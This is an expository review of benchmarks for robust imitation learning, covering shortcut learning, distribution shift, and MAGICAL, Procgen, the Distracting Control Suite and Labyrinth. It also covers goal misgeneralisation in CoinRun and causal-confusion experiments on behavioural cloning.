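# Benchmarks for robust imitation learning: do agents ignore irrelevant visual features?

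## What a demonstration leaves open

Imitation learning methods train an agent, such as a robot arm or a self-driving car, from recorded demonstrations of a task instead of a reward signal. Demonstrations can convey behaviour that is hard to specify in advance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. However, a recording contains the demonstrator's actions and everything the camera saw, with no indication of which parts of the scene the demonstrator was responding to. An agent trained on it may learn the task, or may instead learn to respond to a colour, a background or a camera angle that happened to accompany the task. Benchmarks for robust imitation learning are standard sets of tasks that distinguish these two outcomes, usually by changing part of the scene after training and measuring whether the agent still succeeds.

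### How an agent learns from demonstrations

At each moment the agent receives an observation $x$, typically a camera image, and takes an action $a$, such as a motor command. The policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, is the probability of taking action $a$ on seeing $x$, where $\theta$ is the adjustable parameters of a neural network. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) sets out a strict form of the problem, in which the learner has only these recordings, cannot ask the demonstrator for more during training, and gets no reward.

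The simplest method is behavioural cloning (BC), which treats the recordings as a supervised learning problem: given this image, predict what the demonstrator did. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. If the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 1, that pair adds nothing to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe modern large-scale robot control as resting mainly on behavioural cloning and imitation learning, so the weaknesses of this loss matter well beyond toy problems.

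Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced by Ho and Ermon, trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's. The policy trains in the environment and, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes it, receives a reward for confusing the discriminator.

### Ten demonstrations and the rules that fit them

Suppose someone records ten demonstrations of a robot pushing a red square into the top left corner of a table. The square is the only object, and it starts in the same place every time. At least four rules reproduce all ten recordings: push the red thing, push the square, push whatever block is there, or repeat the same motion without looking. These rules produce different behavior only when the scene changes.

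| Scene | Push the red thing | Push the square | Push any block | Repeat the motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, usual place | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Yellow square, usual place | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Red circle, usual place | succeeds | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Yellow circle, usual place | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Red square, new place | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

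The example resembles one in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020), where an agent that has seen a red square pushed across a workspace should also be able to push a yellow circle. On that reading, the intended rule is "push any block".

Recording more demonstrations of the same kind does not help. Let $r$ be 1 if the object is red and 0 otherwise, let $s$ be 1 if it is square and 0 otherwise, and let the policy push with strength $w_r r + w_s s$. The demonstrator always pushed with strength 1, and $r$ and $s$ were always 1, so every pair of weights with $w_r + w_s = 1$ fits the data perfectly. More red squares would only repeat this equation. On a yellow square, the policy pushes with strength $w_s$, which the data do not constrain. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, give the general version for linear policies. If the inputs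 are correlated, adding to the true weights any vector whose product with the training inputs is zero gives a policy that matches the true one exactly for as long as the correlation lasts. In their running example, a coffee cup always stands beside a bowl, so a robot may learn to reach for the place next to the bowl.

Training still produces one rule, and something other than the demonstrations determines which one. In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a plain three-layer network learned to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, the moons in the other two corners, and the moons were smaller. Shape, size or location would each have solved the task. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers controlled for it. They note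 that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used location, so the rule here depended on the architecture. It can also depend on more arbitrary details. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports that models with equal test scores could rely on different shortcuts even when they were identical except for details such as the random seed used in training.

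### Relevant and irrelevant factors

To describe this more exactly, it helps to treat a scene as a list of factors, meaning properties that can vary: object colour, object position, lighting, camera angle and so on. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, divide the list in two. The relevant factors $u$ are those that determine the correct action, and the irrelevant factors $v$ are all the rest. The camera image is some function of both, $x = g(u, v)$, but the correct action depends on $u$ alone:

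$$p(a \mid x) = p(a \mid u).$$

A policy has learned a shortcut if its output also depends on $v$, that is, if $\pi_\theta(a \mid x) \neq \pi_\theta(a \mid u)$. Xing and colleagues trace this to training data in which $u$ and $v$ are not independent (the later section on training data covers how to measure the strength of that link). In one of their real-robot tests, the training set paired one instruction with one camera viewpoint and a second instruction with another. When they gave the trained policy the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction.

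The ten red squares show that dependence between $u$ and $v$ is sufficient for trouble but not necessary. Colour never varied in those recordings, so it was statistically independent of everything else. "Push the red thing" still fits, because the data don't determine what the policy does with other colours. A training set can therefore leave $v$ uncontrolled either by making it depend on $u$ or by keeping it constant.

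### Why held-out error misses the problem

The usual check in machine learning is to measure the error on data held out of training. For imitation learning, that data consists of held-out demonstrations, which normally come from the same room and show the same red square through the same camera as the training ones. Suppose one policy depends on $u$ alone and is always right, while a second agrees with it on every combination of $u$ and $v$ in the demonstrations and differs on all others. The two policies have the same loss on every held-out example, however many demonstrations are held out. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) make the same point in causal language when they note that the misleading correlates of the expert's action continue to hold in the test set.

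The same argument applies to GAIL. Ho and Ermon show that, without regularisation, their framework recovers a policy that visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert, at the same rates. All four rules for the red square do that in the original scene. Counting the robot's successes there does not distinguish them either, which is why Toyer and colleagues compare evaluation in the demonstration setting to training on the test set.

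Held-out error can also favour the wrong policy. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. Because the marks gave information about the doctors' judgement that the skin itself might not, a model that used them would score better on held-out images than one that ignored them, but would lose that advantage on unmarked skin. De Haan and colleagues found the same problem in imitation learning. Their policy for the video game Pong that could see its own previous action had a lower validation loss than one that could not, but scored worse in play.

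Held-out error misleads for a second reason, which has little to do with visual features. The recent robot evidence mostly concerns this one. A cloned policy's own actions determine what it sees next, so small errors can carry it into situations that no demonstration covers. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports 930 trials in which a cheap robot arm had to pick out a green ball from between two red ones. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of its trials, the arm never left its rest position. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure because the demonstrator always moved. Cutting the idle seconds from the start of the training recordings raised success from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70.

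This is a single-author study of one task, and its error scores average over different numbers of future steps for different policies. But two of the policies use the same number of steps, and with 200 demonstrations their held-out errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11) while their success rates were 38% and 73%. Validation loss can also make a policy seem to be getting worse when it isn't. In Park and Levine's simulated tasks, performance generally held up or improved while validation loss kept rising. Better coverage of the states a robot visits would help with failures like those Cowling found, but not with a policy that has learned to reach for red objects if the target is red in all of those states.

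As a remedy, D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs designed to probe a particular expectation about it. In imitation learning, a stress test uses a test variant, which is a version of the task that has no demonstrations of its own and in which the designer has changed chosen factors.

### Two kinds of shift

A benchmark can change an irrelevant factor in two ways, which match the two ways training data can leave it uncontrolled. In a diversity shift, the test scenes contain values of the factor that never occurred in training. In a correlation shift, the values occurred in training, but their relation to the correct answer has changed. The terms come from *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021), a study of image classifiers.

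Suppose a mat now marks the corner to push the block into, and it lies on the left in half the scenes and on the right in the other half. The mat's position is relevant, but the block's colour is not.

| Training scenes | Test scenes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red block, mat on either side | Yellow block, mat on either side | 1 | 0 |
| Red block with mat on the left, blue with mat on the right | Red and blue blocks, mat on either side | 0 | 0.5 |
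| Red block with mat on the left, blue with mat on the right | Red block with mat on the right, blue with mat on the left | 0 | 1 |

The numbers follow from the definitions of Ye and colleagues. Write $p$ for probabilities in training and $q$ for probabilities at test, and let $z$ run over the values of the irrelevant factor. For a factor with separate values, such as colour here, their integrals become sums:

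$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{z \in S} |p(z) - q(z)|, \qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{z \in T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_a |p(a \mid z) - q(a \mid z)|.$$

$S$ contains the values that occur in only one of the two settings, and $T$ contains those that occur in both. Each measure runs from 0 to 1. In the last row, red always meant "left" in training and always means "right" at test, so the inner sum is 2 for each colour, the square root is 0.5, and the total is 1. A policy that steers by colour would fail every time in the last row and half the time in the row above it.

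*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of the older statistical concept of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

A remedy for one kind of shift may not work on the other. Ye and colleagues compared fifteen specialised training methods with plain training on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. None beat plain training consistently on both groups. Three methods ranked above it on diversity shift and two on correlation shift, but all five ranked below it on the other kind. The methods were tested on fairly small image classifiers, so their ranking may not carry over to robots. Even so, a robot benchmark that only swaps in new table textures does not measure correlation shift.

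### What to ignore and what to adapt to

Ye and colleagues define both shifts as changes in irrelevant factors only, but a robot also meets changes in relevant ones. The robot should act exactly as before if the wall changes colour, which tests invariance, but it must take a different path if the block has moved, which tests responsiveness. Friction is a relevant factor, like the block's position, though a camera cannot record it directly. Toyer and colleagues vary friction and motor strength in one of their test variants without showing either to the agent, so a policy can correct for them only by reacting to how things move.

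Responsiveness requires more from the training data. Ye and colleagues assume that every relevant feature occurs in both training and test, with the same meaning, and they say these features are what make generalisation possible. That assumption fails when a block is somewhere it never appeared in the demonstrations. Ignoring irrelevant features is then not enough, because the policy has to produce actions it has never seen for that position.

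Tests of invariance alone can also give a high score to a useless policy. In the table of rules for the red square, the policy that repeats its motion without using the image passes every change of colour and shape. It would also pass changes of wall colour, lighting or camera angle, but it fails when the block moves. For this reason, one of the MAGICAL test variants shifts every object by a small amount, up to 5% of the possible range. Toyer and colleagues interpret failure on this variant as a sign of severe overfitting, such as memorising a sequence of actions.

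A designer cannot draw up one list of factors that agents should always ignore. Colour doesn't matter when an agent has to push a block into a corner, but it does when the agent has to sort blocks by colour. MAGICAL's colour variant therefore tests whether agents ignore colour in some tasks and whether they respond to it in others. Data augmentation, a common remedy, has the same problem. It trains the policy on randomly altered copies of the images, and recolouring those copies builds in the assumption that colour does not matter. Dai and colleagues point out that this can confuse a robot whose user wants objects of a specific colour.

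One can object that these tests are unfair to the learner. If ten demonstrations fit four rules equally well, an agent that learns "push the red thing" has made no mistake that the data could have corrected, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule depends on who is judging. Toyer and colleagues partly answer the objection by choosing demonstration scenes from which a human observer could infer the goal well enough to solve the test variants. But a human can also draw on experience with many other tasks. Toyer and colleagues expect that an agent, too, will need information beyond the demonstrations of a single task, and they try adding demonstrations of related tasks and assumptions that the designer builds into training.

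## Reinforcement-learning benchmarks and what they leave untested

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, without demonstrations. Researchers long scored imitation methods mainly on tasks built for reinforcement learning, for practical reasons. Error on held-out demonstrations is a poor guide to how good a policy is, so researchers have to run the policy to find out. A reinforcement-learning task provides a simulator to run it in and a reward to grade it, and researchers can use the same reward to train an expert that produces the demonstrations.

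*Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) lists the most common of these tasks. They include balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a weak car out of a valley (MountainCar), playing Atari video games, and making simulated bodies walk, such as the four-legged Ant. The walking tasks are best known from Gym, OpenAI's task collection, which runs them in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

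### What the standard tasks hide

Toyer and colleagues point out that the goal in most of Gym's MuJoCo tasks is to run forward, so an agent has little to infer from the demonstrations. The usual input is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of an image, so it contains no wall colour or camera angle that a policy could wrongly rely on. Gavenski and Rodrigues add that these lists omit limb lengths and goal positions because both are assumed to stay fixed.

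Starting states vary little too. To show the effect, Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one sequence of expert actions in MountainCar, which scored about −106, and replayed it in 100 new episodes without using observations. The replays averaged about −105, better than the −110 at which the task counts as solved. The policy in the red-square example that repeats its motion without looking would therefore solve this task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they looked up the recorded state closest to the current one and copied the expert's action. This scored 3,530, against 3,536 for the expert. The Hopper result is weaker evidence because the lookup uses the observation, but it shows that a policy can score well there without going much beyond its recordings.

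The condition that ends an episode can also reveal the goal. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and a MountainCar episode ends when the car reaches the flag. Suppose a learner receives the same reward $c$ at every step, which carries no information about the task. Its total reward over $T$ steps is $cT$. A positive $c$ therefore favours staying upright in Hopper, because that prolongs the episode, and a negative $c$ favours reaching the flag in MountainCar, because that ends it. GAIL trains its policy on a learned reward, so the sign of that reward alone can produce part of the right behaviour. Toyer and colleagues avoid this problem in MAGICAL by giving all variants of a task the same fixed episode length.

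An early, improvised fix was to change the agent's body between training and testing. Toyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which an algorithm learned from demonstrations on the standard Ant and then faced an Ant with two of its four legs disabled. Several papers on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would make the demonstrations near-optimal, used tests of this kind. An inferred reward for moving forward still applies to the damaged body and can train a new gait, whereas a copied gait is of little use.

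The disabled Ant tests whether an agent has learned the purpose of a motion or only the motion itself. But the number of working legs is relevant to the task because it changes which actions are correct, so an agent could pass this test and still depend on irrelevant features of its training scene. Researchers also made such variants ad hoc, and Toyer and colleagues cite the lack of a standard benchmark as one reason for building theirs.

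### Benchmarks that change the scene

Reinforcement-learning researchers varied the scene because agents could overfit even to large training sets. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels at random. The layout, artwork and object positions change from level to level, but each game's goal, the 15 available actions and the 64-by-64-pixel image format stay the same.

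In the standard test, an agent trains on 500 levels and then plays levels it has not seen. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every game, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. Agents trained on levels in a fixed order became competent at the first several levels but, judging by their scores once the order was random, had learned almost nothing about the game in general. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still describes significant generalisation gaps in all 16 games for leading algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

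Procgen's test levels have new layouts, which call for different actions, and often new artwork, which does not change what the agent should do. An agent that scores lower on these levels than on its training levels may be failing because it cannot find a route or because it doesn't recognise a redrawn enemy, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Procgen also draws its training and test levels from the same generator. If two features always appear together in training because of how the generator works, they also appear together at test, so the benchmark cannot detect an agent that has confused them.

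Two other benchmarks test visual changes alone. Both build on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks such as swinging up a pole or making a two-legged body walk. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, note that the original suite has one camera view, constant lighting and a static background. Every change in the image therefore reflects a change that matters to the task. Their version keeps the physics the same but randomises the colours of all objects, the camera's position and the background, which shows frames from real videos.

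Stone and colleagues first trained agents without distractions and then added one type at a time. The best methods lost half their score at these points:

- **Camera:** shifts of up to 18 degrees in each angle, at 0.9 to 1.3 times the original distance.
- **Colour:** changes of up to 0.6 in each colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Background:** a new background blended into the old one at a weight of less than 0.1.

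The benchmark itself combines all three distractions, and agents also encounter them during training. The table shows mean scores over six tasks, out of 1,000, when the distractions also move during an episode. SAC and QT-Opt are reinforcement-learning algorithms, and random cropping is a simple form of data augmentation.

| Method | No distractions | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 98 | 86 |
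| SAC with random cropping | 836 | 270 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 118 | 87 |
| QT-Opt with random cropping | 820 | 343 | 103 |

In the medium setting, the agents barely outperformed a baseline whose camera faced away from the scene. With cropping, the two algorithms scored about the same on the original tasks, but QT-Opt scored higher on the easy benchmark, so performance on the original tasks was a poor guide to robustness.

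The effects also compounded. In the easy setting, QT-Opt with cropping kept 80% of its score under camera changes alone, 97% under colour changes and 87% under background changes. Under all three together it kept 42%, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the effects were independent. A benchmark that changes only one factor at a time can therefore make an agent look more robust than it would be when several change at once.

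*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) released the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which an agent trains in one fixed environment. At test, the task stays the same, but the benchmark either randomises the colours of the background, floor and body or replaces the background with a natural video. This is a diversity shift, in the terms of the previous section. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021) omitted the easier colour test as already solved, but the harder video test still left room for improvement.

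Most of this progress came from data augmentation. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020), which describes an earlier visually varied version of the suite, had found that advances in representation learning were not enough and that augmentation looked promising. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents need strong augmentations on Hansen and Wang's benchmark, such as applying a random filter to the image or overlaying another picture on it. These resemble the test changes quite closely, so a high score may show that the designer guessed the right kind of change, and it doesn't show that the agent would ignore other kinds.

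### Whether a reward settles the goal

Rewarding the agent for the right outcome removes only some of the ambiguity in the red-square example. An agent that explores can try actions the demonstrator never took, and a robot arm that never leaves its rest position would receive no reward. But the reward can only distinguish rules that lead to different outcomes in the training scenes, so if the block is always red, "push the red thing" earns the same reward as "push any block".

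Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The player starts at the far left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and collecting it ends the level, as in the original design in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Let $R$ be the actual reward, for touching the coin, and let $R'$ be an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, each policy $\pi$ has the same expected total reward $J$ under both:

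$$J_R(\pi) = J_{R'}(\pi).$$

Training on $R$ is then indistinguishable from training on $R'$. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

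A success rate can mislead without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, which looks like partial success. But a policy that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. Two of the five researchers work for the company Aligned AI, and the paper promotes a proprietary remedy, but these figures don't depend on it. Neither figure is directly comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

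Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct control in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible at test. They had trained their agents with another algorithm on nearly 100 million levels, about a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. The agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treated it as invisible. In both studies, the agents mostly followed the direction of the level. Training on more levels did not help because the coin was in the same place in all of them.

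Small changes to the training levels had a much larger effect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. Ignoring the coin could have lost an agent at most 2% of its training reward, so a weak incentive was enough. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and these agents then found it anywhere in the level. The original agents had therefore failed because nothing in training separated the coin from the end of the level, not because new coin positions were too hard.

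The amount of variation required depends on the task. In a maze game where a mouse has to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues confined the cheese to a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though going there had already become an unreliable way to find the cheese.

Another maze experiment tested colour against shape. The agent trained on mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is wrong given the training, because the reward was always both yellow and a line. The agent's preference for colour came from the network or the learning algorithm, as the preference for location did in the stars-and-moons example.

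Parts of the same agent can even learn different rules. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, both used the same convolutional encoder. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. The image features an encoder provides therefore do not by themselves determine which ones the policy will use.

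### What carries over to imitation

The same ambiguity arises in imitation learning. Langosco and colleagues compare their result to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an expert's behaviour can be optimal under two rewards that require different behaviour in other environments. A CoinRun expert that always runs right to a coin at the end of the level gives an imitator no more information about the coin than the reward gave the reinforcement-learning agents. It may give less, because an exploring agent finds out what happens when it stops short of the coin.

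The controls also work for imitation tests, where researchers can just as easily make the target invisible or turn the camera away to find out how much of a score comes from habit.

The remedy is less certain to transfer to imitation learning. In CoinRun, 2% of the training levels was about 2,000 levels, but 2% of 50 demonstrations would be a single recording. A cloned policy also learns from individual frames, and only the frames in that recording where the expert turned aside to reach the coin would show that the coin mattered.

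Nor can one read the scores across. A reinforcement-learning agent practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to, while a policy trained only on recordings does not. Gavenski and Rodrigues argue that this makes generalisation failures in imitation more severe and harder to diagnose. They cite success rates on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, of about 60% for reinforcement learning and 34% for behavioural cloning. The figures come from different papers, so the comparison is only rough. Still, a drop under a new background in the Distracting Control Suite is easier to attribute to vision than the same drop in a cloned policy, whose errors can compound. (A later section covers imitation results on Procgen and the Control Suite.)

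### Labyrinth

Gavenski and Rodrigues built Labyrinth to test imitation learning more cleanly. The agent sees a picture of a maze from above, with a red start tile, a blue goal tile and a green diamond marking its own position, and moves one tile at a time. The software checks that no maze appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. It also stores each maze as a graph, from which it can compute the best action at every tile. Researchers can therefore examine individual decisions as well as whether the agent reached the goal. In Hopper or Atari, the best action is practically impossible to define for most states.

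The table gives success rates on 5 by 5 mazes, with 100 mazes in each set. The IUPE method learns from recorded states without the expert's action labels.

| Method | Training mazes | Validation mazes | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 37% | 6% | 2% |
| GAIL | 61% | 9% | 3% |
| IUPE | 75% | 21% | 5% |
| BC, ten times the training | 100% | 41% | 34% |
| BC with a ResNet-18 encoder | 100% | 56% | 53% |

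The first three rows are weak evidence about generalisation, because the policies had not learned the training mazes. The last two are more informative. With longer training, behavioural cloning solved every training maze and a third of the test mazes. With ResNet-18, a larger standard image network, it solved about half of the test mazes, which leaves a generalisation gap of 47 percentage points.

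Gavenski and Rodrigues also checked which training images were most similar to a new one according to the encoders of methods such as behavioural cloning. The matches could show the agent in a different place but with similar walls around it. Matching images by their walls might also be a shortcut, since two tiles with identical surroundings can require different moves if the goal lies in different directions.

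Labyrinth may also contain a version of the CoinRun problem. In the training mazes, the start is always at the lower left and the goal at the upper right. When the researchers kept the walls and moved only the start, success rates held up, at 40% for behavioural cloning and 80% for IUPE. When they moved the goal too, all six methods they tested fell to 0%. They suggest that the mix of correct actions changed too drastically, since the old routes consisted mostly of moves up and to the right. But the agents may instead have learned to go to the top right corner rather than to the blue goal tile, since both rules fit the demonstrations equally well. The success rates don't distinguish these explanations, but counting how often the agents went to the old corner would help.

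Labyrinth tests whether a policy responds to relevant factors, such as the walls, start and goal, but not whether it ignores irrelevant visual features. None of its four settings, which include locked doors and breakable ice, recolours the tiles or changes the background, so a policy that depended on the exact shade of blue would not be penalised. Because the best actions are known, a test with such changes would be unusually precise. A researcher could recolour a maze, place the agent on each tile in turn and count how many of its choices changed, without accumulated errors affecting the result.

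## Adding a misleading cue on purpose: the causal confusion experiments

In the CoinRun experiments, researchers moved an object after training and watched what the agent did. Another method is to add a misleading cue to the training data. If a network does worse with the cue than without it, and nothing else differs, the cue is responsible. De Haan and colleagues tested behavioural cloning this way, and they introduce the idea with the example of a car's brake light.

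### A light that follows the brake

In a thought experiment, two neural networks of the same design learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives images of only the windscreen. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training loss, but only the one without the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

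An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the driver's choice to brake or not stays the same from one frame to the next 95% of the time. The light in each frame shows the choice from the frame before, so copying the light is right in 95% of recorded frames. Suppose a policy that watches for pedestrians is right in only 90%, because pedestrians can be hard to see. If each policy gives its preferred action a probability equal to its accuracy, the behavioural cloning loss is about 0.20 for copying the light and 0.33 for watching pedestrians. Training therefore favours copying the light, which also scores better on held-out recordings.

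When the policy drives the car, the light is off at the start. The policy copies the light, so it doesn't brake, which keeps the light off, and the policy never brakes. The 5% of frames it got wrong in the recordings were those where the driver started or stopped braking.

This is causal confusion, in which the policy mistakes an effect of the driver's action for its cause. De Haan and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities. The first, $p(a \mid x)$, is how often the driver takes action $a$ when the recordings show $x$. The second, $p(a \mid do(x))$, is how often the driver would take it if someone else had set $x$. Braking is very likely in frames where the light is on, but a passenger who switched the light on by hand would not make the driver brake. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can match the second probability everywhere only if it has identified the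 true causes of the action.

The road is the same in training and testing, but the light now follows the policy's actions instead of the driver's. The result resembles a correlation shift, except that the policy causes it by driving. Running the policy is therefore enough to test for this kind of confusion, without a separate test variant.

### The previous-action tests

To test the brake-light problem, De Haan and colleagues showed the policy the expert's previous action. For MountainCar and Hopper, they added it to the list of input numbers without marking which entry it was. The control network received random noise in that entry. For three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown), they drew a symbol for the previous action on each frame, while the control network saw the ordinary frames. Both networks had the same architecture and trained on the same demonstrations, which came from reinforcement-learning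 agents.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" plots reward against the number of demonstrations. Policies trained without the misleading cue approached the expert's reward as the training set grew. Policies trained with it either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, and in Pong the policy with the cue had lower validation loss but also lower reward.

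Checking each input's correlation with the expert's action would not have exposed the misleading cue. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits, so ranking the inputs by correlation would put the cue above a true cause. Standard methods for finding causes in recorded data instead test whether an input still gives information about the action once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs gave almost none, 0.013 to 0.027 bits, because the previous state and action largely determine the current state.

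### Searching for the inputs that matter

Since recordings alone do not identify the causes, de Haan and colleagues let the learner gather more evidence. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe each observation $X$ by $n$ features, and let a mask $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones specify which features the policy may use.
2. Train one network, $f([X \odot G, G])$, to predict the expert's action under randomly drawn masks. The product $X \odot G$ sets the hidden features to zero. The network also receives $G$ itself, so it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value happens to be zero.
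3. Try out different masks. The learner can run an episode with each and record the total reward. Alternatively, it can find states where the masks lead to very different actions and ask an expert what to do there.
4. Fit a weight to each feature that reflects how much its inclusion helped, try more masks that the weights favour, and finally keep the best one.

The brake light example has two features, the pedestrian and the light, so there are four possible masks. The car would crash with the mask that shows only the light, but not with the one that shows only the pedestrian. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ masks, or about a billion for the 30 features used in Pong. The search is feasible because the last step uses only $n$ weights, but this assumes that each feature helps or hurts independently of the others.

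On MountainCar and Hopper, this search found the correct mask and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about states the policy has reached, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach a comparable reward. On Pong and UpNDown, trial episodes improved the policy until it performed as well as one that used the same kind of features without the cue. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games, so the successful Atari results depended on a reward signal, which strict imitation learning does not provide.

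The method also needs disentangled features, in which each number describes a separate property of the scene. If one number mixes the ball's position with the misleading symbol, no mask can keep one and hide the other. For the Atari games, a separate network (a variational autoencoder) compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. As a check in Pong, the researchers randomised the numbers their method had rejected and reconstructed the image. The symbol changed, but the ball and paddles did not move. In MountainCar, they deliberately mixed the three inputs with a random rotation, and reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

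By contrast, GAIL's learning curves with and without the cue did not differ significantly, though it needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper and never rose above chance on the Atari games. A plausible reason the cue made no significant difference is that GAIL's policy acts in the environment during training, where copying the previous action soon leads to behaviour unlike the expert's.

GAIL may still be vulnerable to other cues. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) argues that the discriminator can rely on spurious correlations and pass them on to the policy. The paper adds a penalty that favours features whose relation to the discriminator's output is stable across different sources of data. In one set-up, this raised GAIL's mean reward on the simulated Ant from 2,163 to 4,291, though results varied widely in both cases. But that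 task had no planted cue, so the gain may come from regularisation in general. In a simpler navigation task, plain GAIL outperformed all four penalised versions at one of the training settings.

### Whether a planted cue is a fair test

The cue is artificial. Pong doesn't normally show the expert's last move on the screen, and the researchers chose this cue knowing it would predict the next action well. Their tests show that causal confusion can occur, but not that it is common.

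De Haan and colleagues respond with evidence from driving, where memory can mislead a policy in the same way as the symbol. A record of where the car has been is useful, but it also shows what the driver was just doing. They reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past path. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

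| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove only about half as far. This matches the pattern in Pong, although here there was no planted cue. The evidence is indirect, because the figures do not show that the policy failed by repeating itself. De Haan and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested their remedy only in simpler, synthetic settings.

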